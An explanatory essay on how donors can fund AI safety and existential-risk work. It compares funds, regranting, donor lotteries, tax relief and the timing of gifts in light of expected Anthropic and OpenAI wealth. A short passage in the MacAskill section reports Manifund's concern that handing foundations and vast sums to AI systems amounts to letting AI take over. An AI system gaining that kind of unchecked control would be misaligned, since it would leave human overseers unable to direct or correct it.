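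| Pathogen sensor | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Test of AI honesty | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Nuclear winter study | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

If Ben drops out, Tom has only Ana's $10,000 and spends it all on the nuclear winter study. Priya has to pay for the whole sensor and has $10,000 left for the AI test. Ben's $20,000 therefore adds $15,000 to the study and $5,000 to the AI test, although the only evaluator he trusts thinks the test is worthless. Displacement still happens when funders cooperate, but the software at least lets them see it.

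Tom could also cheat by pretending to have no interest in the sensor. Priya would then pay for all of it, and he would have another $5,000 for the nuclear winter study. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, admits that people can game the system somewhat, but says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that they can't do it without being obvious. That is believable when a dozen people know each other and read each other's notes, but would be less so if the platform grew to hundreds of funders.

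### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't collect donations from the public. It runs the S-process mainly for Tallinn and publishes most of the resulting grants. Its first announced round, in late 2019, paid out about $2 million, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2025 the fund expected to distribute about $35 million.

The process favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everyone quite likes. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Six evaluators in the main group accounted for only $46,000 of that, and three in a group assigned to look at freedom accounted for the rest. (The institute's president, Nate Soares,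 was one of the six.)

Letting each person recommend grants without a veto from the others is a good way to find unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it also makes it easier for one mistaken enthusiast to fund a harmful project. The others can object publicly, as at least two did in 2025 to a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio. Small donors who use the fund's list as a guide should pay attention to these objections, which the fund marks with asterisks.

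A second list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), is more useful to them. The fund reran its algorithm to see what the evaluators would have done with more money. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, would have received $780,000 of an extra $5 million, but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. By the evaluators' numbers, much of SecureBio's unmet need was more urgent than most of METR's.

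Hardly any other funder publishes estimates of what an extra dollar would achieve at named organisations. But these estimates are from 2025, and either group may have raised the money since. The fund published similar lists in 2024 and 2025, so a donor in December 2026 should look for a newer one. The evaluators' interests also limit what the lists cover. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that year's money for AI and only $2.5 million for biosecurity.

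The fund also makes matching pledges, which small donors can trigger. In 2025 it promised about $8.8 million to 29 organisations on the condition that they raised money elsewhere. Each organisation chose its own matching rate. The Flourishing Future Foundation would get $3 for every dollar it raised, up to $270,000, so it would need to raise $90,000 to receive the full amount. The AI safety group FAR AI would get 25 cents per dollar and have to raise almost $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000.

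All the 2025 pledges had expired by October 2026, but the programme continued in that year's round. Before relying on a match, a donor should ask the charity when the match ends and how much of the pledge is left. Habryka decided not to give matching pledges special treatment on Lightcone Commons. A commenter whose organisation had received a matching pledge welcomed the decision, saying that a lot of matching money would have been given anyway.

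### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opens the same method to any funder who might distribute at least $50,000 in a round. It charges a 5% fee on top of the grants, made up of 2% for the evaluators and 3% for the platform, so someone who makes $100,000 of grants pays $105,000. Funders who send the money themselves still pay the platform's share, though the largest funders get a discount.

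A funder who brings her own evaluator can finish in two or three hours. Habryka suggests spending about 10 hours to choose among the platform's evaluators, or 50 to choose projects directly. Funders can withdraw until they lock in their final decisions. After that they have two months to pay, and Habryka will permanently ban anyone who doesn't.

Evaluators don't have to consider every application, which should help with the overload seen at the older fund. Mowshowitz faced more than 200 applications there in 2026 and wrote that nobody could keep that many in their head. The fund expected him to work 30 hours, but he sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time. He also thought his choices deserved vastly more money than the round had.

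A less obvious problem with the 2% fee is that an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000 whether the grants are good or bad, but earns nothing for advising a funder to keep her money for a better year. Funders can stop using an evaluator whose grants turn out badly, but with existential risk research they may not find out for years.

Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave another $10 million. Tentative contributions from other funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, totaled about $14 million, so the condition was likely to be met without new funders.

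By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and posted a report on them. The round was probably larger than planned, because Manifund's November forecast for the platform was $45 million in 2026 and the second round won't produce grants until about January 2027. Small donors can use the report, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists, to find projects that might still need money. They can't read most of the reasoning behind the grants, because evaluators share it only with other participants.

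Projects that can't wait three months may get money from a direct grantor, someone with a budget from a funder to spend without asking for approval. If the other evaluators approve the project in the next full round, the first part of its grant repays the grantor's budget. A grantor with $100,000 could therefore support a long series of good projects with the same money, and would run out only by choosing projects that the other evaluators reject.

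### Manifund and regranting

Direct grantors do a form of regranting, and Manifund runs its regranting in public. Its regrantors post their grants on its website, usually with their reasons, where anyone can read them, ask questions in the comments or add money. In 2025 about $6 million moved through the site in 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000 each.

A donor can also skip the regrantors and choose projects herself. Each project's organizers set a funding goal, a minimum and a deadline. If pledges reach the minimum in time, the project gets the money. Otherwise, the money returns to the donors' accounts on the site. They can use it for another project but generally can't withdraw it, because they have already given it to Manifund, a charity.

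Suppose a researcher needs at least $20,000 to take six months off work, and 40 people would each give $500. A minimum lets them all pledge safely. Without one, each might worry that the researcher would raise only $3,000 and achieve nothing with it. If nobody else would have stepped in, the project needed all 40 donors, so it makes more sense to credit each with $500 of it than to credit the last donor with the whole $20,000, since the other 39 could claim the same.

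Manifund leaves quality control largely to its users. In 2024, the projects on its *Oliver Habryka* page included AI safety research sprints, a translation of an AI course into Brazilian Portuguese, and a circuit board that five teenagers were designing to process brain signals. Some of these may have been excellent, but a donor who can't tell which would do better to follow a regrantor whose past choices she has checked. The site's public record makes those choices fairly easy to check.

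### Professionally managed funds

Until recently, donors who wanted a professional to choose where their money went could give to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 Longview collected $1.5 million for the fund from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each, and used it to support six organisations working on AI policy and research. According to Giving What We Can, the fund was closing by the autumn of 2026.

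Longview's private funds for advanced AI, digital minds and nuclear weapons policy are for people who give more than $100,000. Longview sends reports on these funds only to donors, which it says allows it to support riskier or confidential projects. One commenter praised the AI fund but doubted that the digital minds fund would do much good. He expected it to lead people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious and neglect what kinds of minds might fill the distant future. The fund's manager replied that he was aiming at the distant future too, and that broad research was one of the best ways to prepare for it. Donors considering the digital minds fund may want to work out which view they share.

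The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, is closer to the old Long-Term Future Fund. Caleb Parikh is its managing director, and some of his former colleagues planned to keep making grants there part-time. It focuses on AI but will also fund work such as building the AI safety community. It planned to put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, so some of its donors' money may end up with the evaluators there.

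JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to make urgent grants quickly. It pools money from several donors. Part of that money goes to the British government's Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the project and announced 60 initial grants. Small donors can see some of the fund's other grants on Manifund and give to the same projects. Before giving to this fund or the ARM Fund, they should check that it is taking new donations and ask how much goes to running costs.

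Some of these routes rely on the same people. Parikh runs the ARM Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz and Soares have both judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and signed up to do the same for Lightcone Commons. A donor who splits her money among four funds to get four opinions may therefore get the same person's opinion several times.

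### Giving directly to an organisation

Giving directly avoids these people's fees and blind spots, but the donor has to do the research. Giving What We Can takes donations for 11 programmes that reduce global catastrophic risks, covering AI, nuclear security and pandemics. Mowshowitz publishes a long annual guide to charities he has looked at, and planned a 2026 edition. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai as a public database of AI safety projects where people share evaluations and donors can coordinate. Grantmaking.ai also ran the trial round with 58 unfunded endorsements.

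Many small research groups aren't charities themselves, so a larger charity receives their money and handles the accounts, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to AI Safety Camp went to a charity called Ashgro. To support such a group, a donor pays the sponsor and names the project, and she should ask what the sponsor charges.

Even a $20 direct gift is useful if the organisation has room for more money and the donor has spent little time deciding where to give. Forty hours of research is far too much for a $100 gift and still a lot for a $5,000 one.

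### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery reduces that cost. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool and gets a 5% chance of deciding where the whole pool goes.

5% × $100,000 = $5,000

On average she directs exactly as much money as before. But she does the research only if she wins.

5% × 40 hours = 2 hours

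If 20 people each put $5,000 into a donor lottery, only the winner has to research where to give, so the group spends 40 hours instead of 800. The winner could also reasonably spend 200 hours on the decision, which would be too long for a $5,000 gift. If the charity holding the pool agrees, she might be able to use options that require $100,000, such as Longview's private funds.

A donor with bad judgment wastes the same amount on average whether or not he enters the lottery, though people often worry that someone like him will win. He would have wasted his own $5,000 anyway, and with the lottery he wastes $100,000 one time in 20. Nobody's ticket changes how much anyone else can expect to direct. The lottery does add risk, since someone who puts in $5,000 has a 95% chance of a stranger deciding where her money goes. This shouldn't bother someone who cares only about the average amount of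 good done, but most people would reasonably find it a little disappointing.

A donor lottery doesn't suit someone who already knows of an exceptional project. If a friend needs $5,000 for work that nobody else will fund, a direct gift is certain to pay for it. A $5,000 ticket in a $100,000 lottery has only a 5% chance of paying for it, and the winner would then have to find uses for the other $95,000. *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* generally recommends lotteries but makes this exception for people with unusual ideas.

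*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* objects that donor lotteries are hard to explain, so only committed effective altruists enter, and they would probably have given fairly well anyway. It recommends EA Funds as a simpler way to get the same benefit. That argument was stronger when EA Funds still had the Long-Term Future Fund, which had years of grants that donors could examine. A lottery is also pointless for someone who would give her winnings to a fund.

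The size of a lottery depends partly on a backstop, a wealthy donor who buys the unsold tickets. If people enter $60,000 in a $100,000 lottery, the backstop covers the other $40,000 and has a 40% chance of winning. A draw in January 2023 had a $2 million prize. Later that year the prize was $100,000, and Giving What We Can (2023) was looking for more backstop money. The prize was $200,000 in December 2024. A lottery may not be open in December 2026, so donors should check with Giving What We Can before setting money aside for one.

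### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who decides | Smallest practical gift | Cost to the donor | What the public can see | Open to the public in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor | Any amount | Research time | Depends on the organisation | Yes |
| Manifund | The donor or a regrantor | Tens of dollars | Time to read proposals | Projects, grants and comments | Yes |
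| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | Any amount | Little time | Has promised regular reports | Yes |
| ARM Fund | Mostly part-time managers | Ask the fund | Little time | Ask the fund | Check first |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | A small staff | Ask the fund | Little time | Its grants through Manifund | Check first |
| Longview's public fund | Longview's staff | None | None | Annual report for 2025 | No, closing |
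| Longview's private funds | Longview's staff | $100,000 | Little time | Almost nothing | Large donors only |
| Lightcone Commons | The funder and her chosen evaluators | $50,000 a round | 5%, plus 2 to 50 hours | A report on the first round | Large donors only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Its evaluators and funders | None | Free to copy | Most grants, and some unmet needs | No |
| Donor lottery | The winner | About $1,000 | 2 hours on average for a $5,000 ticket | Depends on the winner | Check first |

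For most people with less than $10,000, the practical options are a direct gift, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. The Transformative AI Fund takes the least time but has the shortest record. Someone willing to spend an evening reading could use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest lists to choose an organisation and give to it directly. This avoids fees and uses evaluation work that rich donors have already paid for.

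### Tax relief and donor-advised funds

In the UK, a charity can claim Gift Aid of 25% on a taxpayer's donation, so a gift of £100 becomes £125. A donor who pays 40% income tax can claim back another £25. The donor must have paid at least as much tax as she and the charity reclaim in total, and the recipient must qualify as a charity in the UK, which most American research groups don't. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* counts Gift Aid towards a donor's ticket, so £4,000 buys a £5,000 entry before any payment fees.

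American tax rules on charitable gifts changed in 2026. People who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple. People who itemise can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their income, and those in the top tax bracket save at most 35 cents per dollar. Gifts to individuals, companies and lobbying groups usually aren't deductible at all.

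A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when she pays in and can recommend grants later, but the charity legally owns the money. These accounts are most useful to people who have a very high income in one year or own shares that have risen a lot, since donating the shares usually avoids tax on the gain.

Donor-advised funds do much less for someone on an ordinary salary. A single American who earns $60,000, gives $6,000 a year directly to charities and has nothing else to itemise can deduct $1,000 a year on top of the standard deduction, or $3,000 over three years. If she instead puts three years of gifts into a donor-advised fund at once, she can deduct $17,700 of the $18,000, but she gives up the standard deduction of $16,100 and so gains only $1,600. She would save more tax by giving directly each year.

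## Whether to give now or later

Money in a donor-advised fund is committed to charity, but the donor still decides when a charity gets it. The donor can invest it for twenty years and then give away a larger sum. People with ordinary savings face the same choice each year between giving now and giving later, and so do people who have just become rich from AI.

### When waiting does more good

Waiting is better than giving now if

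growth × relative value × chance > 1

Growth is how many dollars the donor will have later for each one she has today. Relative value is the good a dollar does later divided by the good it does today. Chance is the probability that the money will still be useful later and that she will still give it.

Suppose a donor can double $10,000 in ten years and expects a dollar to do 80% as much good then as now. On these numbers alone, waiting would do 1.6 times as much good as giving now. But if there is a 5% chance each year that she loses interest, needs the money herself or finds that it's too late to help, the chance that the money still does any good after ten years is only about 60%. That lowers the expected good from waiting to about 96% of the good from giving now.

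2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

She would do slightly more good by giving now.

People who expect AI to transform the economy use much larger numbers. Imagine that AI shares rise tenfold, and that total giving to AI safety rises twentyfold, partly because many other donors own the same shares. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to the total, as it does with logarithmic returns, then

10 × 1/20 = 0.5

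If a donor waits until she has ten times as much to give, and the field grows from $2 billion to $40 billion in the meantime, her gift has half the effect, even if she is certain to give it. Her original $10,000 would have been one part in 200,000 of the field, while the later $100,000 is one part in 400,000.

This answer depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress instead grows with the square root of funding, a twentyfold increase in funding makes an additional dollar only about 4.5 times less valuable, and waiting more than doubles the donation's effect.

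### Trammell's patient donor

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, developed the best-known argument for waiting in papers from around 2020. Most people are impatient, meaning they would rather have a benefit this year than next year just because it comes sooner. Borrowers therefore have to pay them interest to put off spending. A patient donor, who cares equally about people whenever they live, can collect that interest without minding the wait. In the simplest versions of Trammell's model, impatient donors fund everything at first while the patient donor only invests, and later she funds everything from a much larger fortune.

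Over a century the gain can be large. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 grows to about $131. If the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 3% a year, because people get richer and the cheapest ways to help them run out, $131 will do as much good as about $6.80 does today. But a fund can lose its money to fraud or confiscation, and its trustees can drift away from its purpose. A 1% chance of this each year reduces the $6.80 to $2.50 on average, and a 2% chance reduces it to about 90 cents. (All of these rates are invented.)

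The argument for investing now and giving later suits a donor who expects the world's problems to stay much the same for a long time. But a fund that matures in a century can't prevent a catastrophe in the next ten years, so the argument doesn't suit someone who gives to existential risk research because she believes in a time of perils, in which the danger is high now and will soon pass.

### Ransohoff's forecast

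Trammell's patient donor grows rich while other donors spend, but in AI safety the other donors may soon become much richer too. The most widely quoted forecast is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), for which Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of AI wealth in May.

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
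| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their 13% of a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of their charitable accounts, scaled up | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |

She assumed that these donors would want to give away 10% a year.

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

She chose 10% because American foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15% a year, the total would be $111 billion, which she rounds to about $100 billion. Americans give around $600 billion a year to charity, so either figure would be a noticeable increase. Both figures include donations to every cause the donors might choose, from malaria to local schools.

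Ransohoff called this napkin maths, and her largest number, the OpenAI Foundation's $22 billion of the $37 billion a year, is the least convincing. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is less than 0.5% of its stake. It has also promised $25 billion, but without a deadline. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving suspects that it will eventually have to follow the rules for private foundations, which must pay out 5% a year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be $11 billion.

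### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's part of the forecast became easier to check in the autumn. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later.

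The charitable commitments consist of shares, and almost none of the cash from Anthropic's listing went to the people who made them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale held alongside it, which it plans to use for general corporate purposes, including computing. Existing shareholders who sold got about $2 billion.

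Anthropic's own largest commitment is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October. It has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into the fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The first increase would come at about $124.50 a share if the starting point is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported.

Employees can also pledge shares to charity, and about half of them have. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges, so a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of shares directs $4 million. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The match has a cost to the company's other investors. Weinberg reported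 in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a non-cash expense in the accounts it showed to prospective investors.

The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares. The table values all these commitments at $87.64 a share. The figures for the employees and the match are based on TechCrunch's estimates, adjusted for the fall in the share price.

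| Commitment | Value | How firm it is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | about $21 billion | Depends on employees following through | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | about $49 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts | After the employees give |
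| Founders' pledges | about $118 billion | Revocable and not legally binding | By 18 November 2027, some around mid-May |

The dates are the latest on which the selling restrictions can end. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days from the listing and the founders up to 365, but either period can end earlier if the company has published certain quarterly results. Even after the restrictions end, charities may not receive anything for years, because an employee can move shares into a donor-advised fund in May, get the tax deduction and leave them there.

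None of these commitments is as firm as a direct donation to a charity. The Public Benefit Fund comes closest because the shares have already been transferred, but the recipient is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund. The founders' pledges are the weakest. In the share filing, which Canelakes quotes, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided on amounts, dates or recipients. They may well keep their word, but a charity shouldn't hire anyone based on these pledges, as people who planned around FTX's promises learned in 2022.

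Anthropic's cash promises include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $150 million for a fellowship that places workers at nonprofits, and $200 million to study and soften AI's effects on jobs. Together these come to less than 0.3% of what the fund, the employees' pledges and the match are worth on paper.

Adding the new fund and using the November prices raises Ransohoff's $370 billion to about $480 billion, and 10% of that is $48 billion a year. The total would have grown more if the founders owned 13% of the company, as she estimated. The Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, valued their pledges at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that they own about 9%.

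### Why sceptics expect less

Rich people have often promised to give away fortunes and then given slowly. In 2010 some of the world's wealthiest people signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to donate most of their money. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the follow-through underwhelming. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, as saying that the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently given away 10% or more of their fortunes each year.

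Reich offered a similar figure, 1% to 1.5% a year, and blamed the wealth advisers who were already selling donor-advised funds to Anthropic's employees. These funds don't have to pay out anything, and the firms that hold them earn fees for as long as the money stays. Berger replied that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so some people may empty theirs quickly while others leave them untouched for life.

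The 1.2% figure is good evidence about what the founders will give, since they still own their shares and can change their minds. It is much weaker evidence about the OpenAI Foundation, which can't spend its wealth on personal luxuries, or about shares that employees have already put into charitable accounts. A sceptical forecast should therefore treat the pools separately. It could assume that the founders give 1.2% of their wealth, or about $1.7 billion a year, that the OpenAI Foundation stays at $1 billion, that the Public Benefit Fund gives nothing, and that the employees' accounts, worth $70 billion with the match, pay out 15%.

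$1.7 billion + $1 billion + $10.5 billion ≈ $13 billion a year

That is about a third of Ransohoff's lower figure, and nearly all of it comes from the employees. If their accounts paid out only 5%, the total would be about $6 billion.

These donors may also give sooner than earlier ones did. Reich pointed out that people who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years should want to give before then, while charity is still needed. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that the sense of extreme peril around AI should make its donors feel more urgency, though he thinks few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Adam Nash also expects young employees to give quickly, but he runs a company that sells donor-advised funds.

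### How much of it would go to AI safety

Much of the money in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will go elsewhere. Anthropic has mentioned donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers as possible uses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That excludes campaigns for AI laws, though Anthropic has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

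Other causes are competing hard for the employees' money. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes one proposal to develop and deliver new vaccines for the world's poorest people and another to spend $50 billion a year effectively. Animal charities have approached donors' advisers. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour effective altruist organisations and AI safety research, but effective altruists also give a lot to global health and animal welfare.

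The table shows new money for AI safety, in billions of dollars a year, for different totals and shares. Manifund expects the whole field to receive about $1.85 billion in 2026.

| New giving to all causes | 5% to AI safety | 10% to AI safety | 30% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | 0.65 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| $37 billion | 1.85 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| $100 billion | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The field would grow by about a third under the sceptical total and a 5% share, and would triple under Ransohoff's lower total and a 10% share. In the second case, if AI share prices then rose tenfold and the new donors kept giving the same fraction of their wealth, the field would be about 21 times its present size. So the twentyfold growth in the first example is possible, but it requires both a large charitable response and a huge rise in share prices.

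### If AI shares crash

A donor who waits also has to decide what to invest in meanwhile. AI shares have a drawback, even for someone who expects AI to succeed, because they would make her rich at the same time as the other donors. If the shares crashed, she would have little left when the field most needed money.

Suppose a boom and a crash are equally likely. In the boom, AI shares rise tenfold and funding rises twentyfold. In the crash, the shares lose 80% of their value and funding does not change. The table shows the effect of waiting, with the effect of giving now set to 1.

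| What she holds | Boom | Crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Cash | 0.05 | 1 | 0.53 |

Giving now is better than either way of waiting, but cash is the better of the two. If the crash also cut the field's funding in half, each dollar would do twice as much good, and the average for cash would rise to about 1.03. A donor who thinks a crash is likely therefore has good reason to hold some money back. After FTX collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund had to turn down applications it would have accepted a year earlier, and a donor with savings could have funded those projects.

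A crash in Anthropic's share price is plausible. Even the field's established funding may depend partly on that price, because Coefficient Giving's main backers were early investors in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a nonprofit.

### Kaufman's case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman usually gives away half his income. In December 2025 he was considering using some of his savings to give more, because he expected Anthropic's employees to have billions of dollars to give and to care about many of the same things he did (*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, 2025).

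He imagined having $200,000 for a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he splits his money evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives it all now, it gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The $100,000 he moves from next year to this year increases this year's budget by 9%, but would have increased next year's by only 1%. If the good done each year grows with the logarithm of that year's budget, his money does 73% more good if he gives it all now than if he splits it, and about nine times as much as if he gives it all next year.

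Kaufman thought he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, if its employees had to wait a long time to sell shares, or if they wanted to fund different things. The first two are now less likely, because Anthropic went public seven months before the median date of June 2027 given by a prediction market he cited, and at five times the valuation he had used. The third is still possible, since employees have hardly begun to give.

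His advice turned out well for AI safety, though not for the reason he gave. Funding more than tripled in 2026, mostly because of Coefficient, while most of Anthropic's shares were still locked up. By the logarithmic rule, a dollar given in December 2025 did about three times as much good as one given a year later.

But that rule may not apply from year to year. If the danger is still far off, Kaufman's early $200,000 might only fund work a year before the new money would have paid for it. A donor who waited and earned a good return would then do more, because she could add a larger sum to the same final total.

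Kaufman bases his answer on running a project that looks for new pathogens, where he has found that expanding takes time. A group may be able to use $10 million in 2028 if it hires its first manager in 2026, but not if it starts in 2028. Early money is valuable if it makes later money more useful, and much less so if it only gets a paper written a year before someone else would have written it. Kaufman regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

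### MacAskill's case for holding most of the money

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, thinks large donors should hold on to most of their money. He and Tom Davidson, a colleague at the research group Forethought, discussed the idea in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They described it as early-stage research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves, making progress far faster than it is today.

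MacAskill thinks a donor who takes this possibility seriously should expect investments to grow by perhaps ten to a hundred times, because financial markets haven't priced it in. He also thinks the money would buy much more during the explosion than before it. Organisations today struggle to hire good people, but AI systems able to replace human researchers would remove that limit. A donor could pay for thousands of them to work on pandemic protection, computer security or understanding how AI models work. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find unusually good bargains.

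In a draft that Manifund's staff saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give only 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30% to 50%, which would still leave at least half the money for the 2030s. On a budget of $10 billion, MacAskill's estimate comes to $500 million and Manifund's to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

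Manifund's main objection to waiting is that other donors' money will grow too, since most future donors who believe in an intelligence explosion already own AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of all funding this year. If she waits until she has $10 billion, philanthropists may be giving $1 trillion a year, and she would provide only 1% of it.

The comparison exaggerates a sound point. One billion dollars is about half of this year's funding for AI safety, but $1 trillion a year is ten times the top of Ransohoff's range for every cause. If AI safety received a tenth of the top of that range, or $10 billion, the donor would provide 10% of the funding. That is a fifth of her share today. Her share would fall to a fiftieth of today's only if AI safety received the full $100 billion.

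Cheap AI researchers also help MacAskill's argument less than they seem to. If they make research ten times cheaper, the donor's dollar buys ten times as much, but so does everyone else's, and with logarithmic returns the two effects cancel out. The donor gains only if she moves faster than the others, or if the new researchers can do work that no amount of money could buy before, such as studying a dangerous AI system that doesn't exist yet.

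Manifund also worries about who would be in charge by then. MacAskill suggests that a donor might hand much of the running of a foundation to AI systems that share her aims. Manifund thinks that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems so that they can make AI safe sounds a lot like letting AI take over. At the least, somebody has to find out whether those systems can be trusted before relying on their research, and that work has to start before the explosion.

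The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill divides possible spending into ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now on things that will let donors give more, and more effectively, when it matters most. He thinks the third option often looks best. Manifund agrees but thinks most ordinary giving has the same effect, because starting an organisation and learning what works both take years. MacAskill admits that his whole argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on slow lessons from the real world that AI labour cannot speed up.

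MacAskill and Manifund disagree more about how much a donor can spend well today. MacAskill puts it at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund's counterexamples include elections, the purchase of a college and $100 million for its own regranting programme, which would benefit Manifund itself. None of them shows that existential risk research could absorb billions quickly.

One reader of Manifund's reply doubted the investment returns instead. The reader argued that if such returns were easy to earn without large risks, everyone able to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

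### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens put a lot of money from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund. He now earns very little, so the fund may hold most of what he will ever give. He built the model in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) to decide how much of the fund to donate each year.

He assumes his money will stop mattering after the singularity, when AI transforms the world. The effects of early gifts have more time to compound, but later gifts can draw on better information. He doesn't know which matters more, so he wants to give the same amount every year until then. He would give 20% of the fund each year if he knew the singularity was five years away, or 10% if it was ten.

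If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he divides the fund in half and follows one plan with each half. In each of the first five years he gives

½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%

and in each of the next five he gives 5%, if the singularity hasn't happened.

Dickens then replaced the two dates with a full range of possible dates, with a median seven years away. He tried two distributions, one of which gives more weight to very distant dates. Under both, the best plan is to give about 20% of the starting amount in the first year, or about $10,000 from a $50,000 fund, and less each year after that. The first gift is larger than a seventh of the fund because a short timeline raises it by more than an equally likely long one lowers it. Dickens recommends redoing the calculation every year with new information.

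The model leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought this a serious omission and considered returns of 50% to 100% a year reasonable for funds that specialise in AI, based on their past results. Dickens replied that he assumes about 5% after inflation, and that shares which have done very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Over three years, $10,000 would grow to $80,000 at 100% a year, but only to about $11,600 at 5%.

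The model also leaves out other people's giving. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, wrote that he gives partly because he expects others to give more soon. Adding this expectation to the model would make the first gifts larger. Dickens and MacAskill's most basic disagreement is about the arrival of very powerful AI, which Dickens treats as the date when his money becomes useless and MacAskill sees as the start of the best time to spend.

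### What this means for a small donor

Even MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A billionaire who tried to give everything away this year would soon run out of excellent projects, so she has a reason to spread her gifts over time, but someone with $5,000 wouldn't run out.

Small donors also have fewer ways to earn the returns that would make waiting worthwhile. The AI funds that Dickens's commenter had in mind are hard to get into unless you are very wealthy. Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares, but a tenfold rise from the listing price would require the company to be worth $15 trillion.

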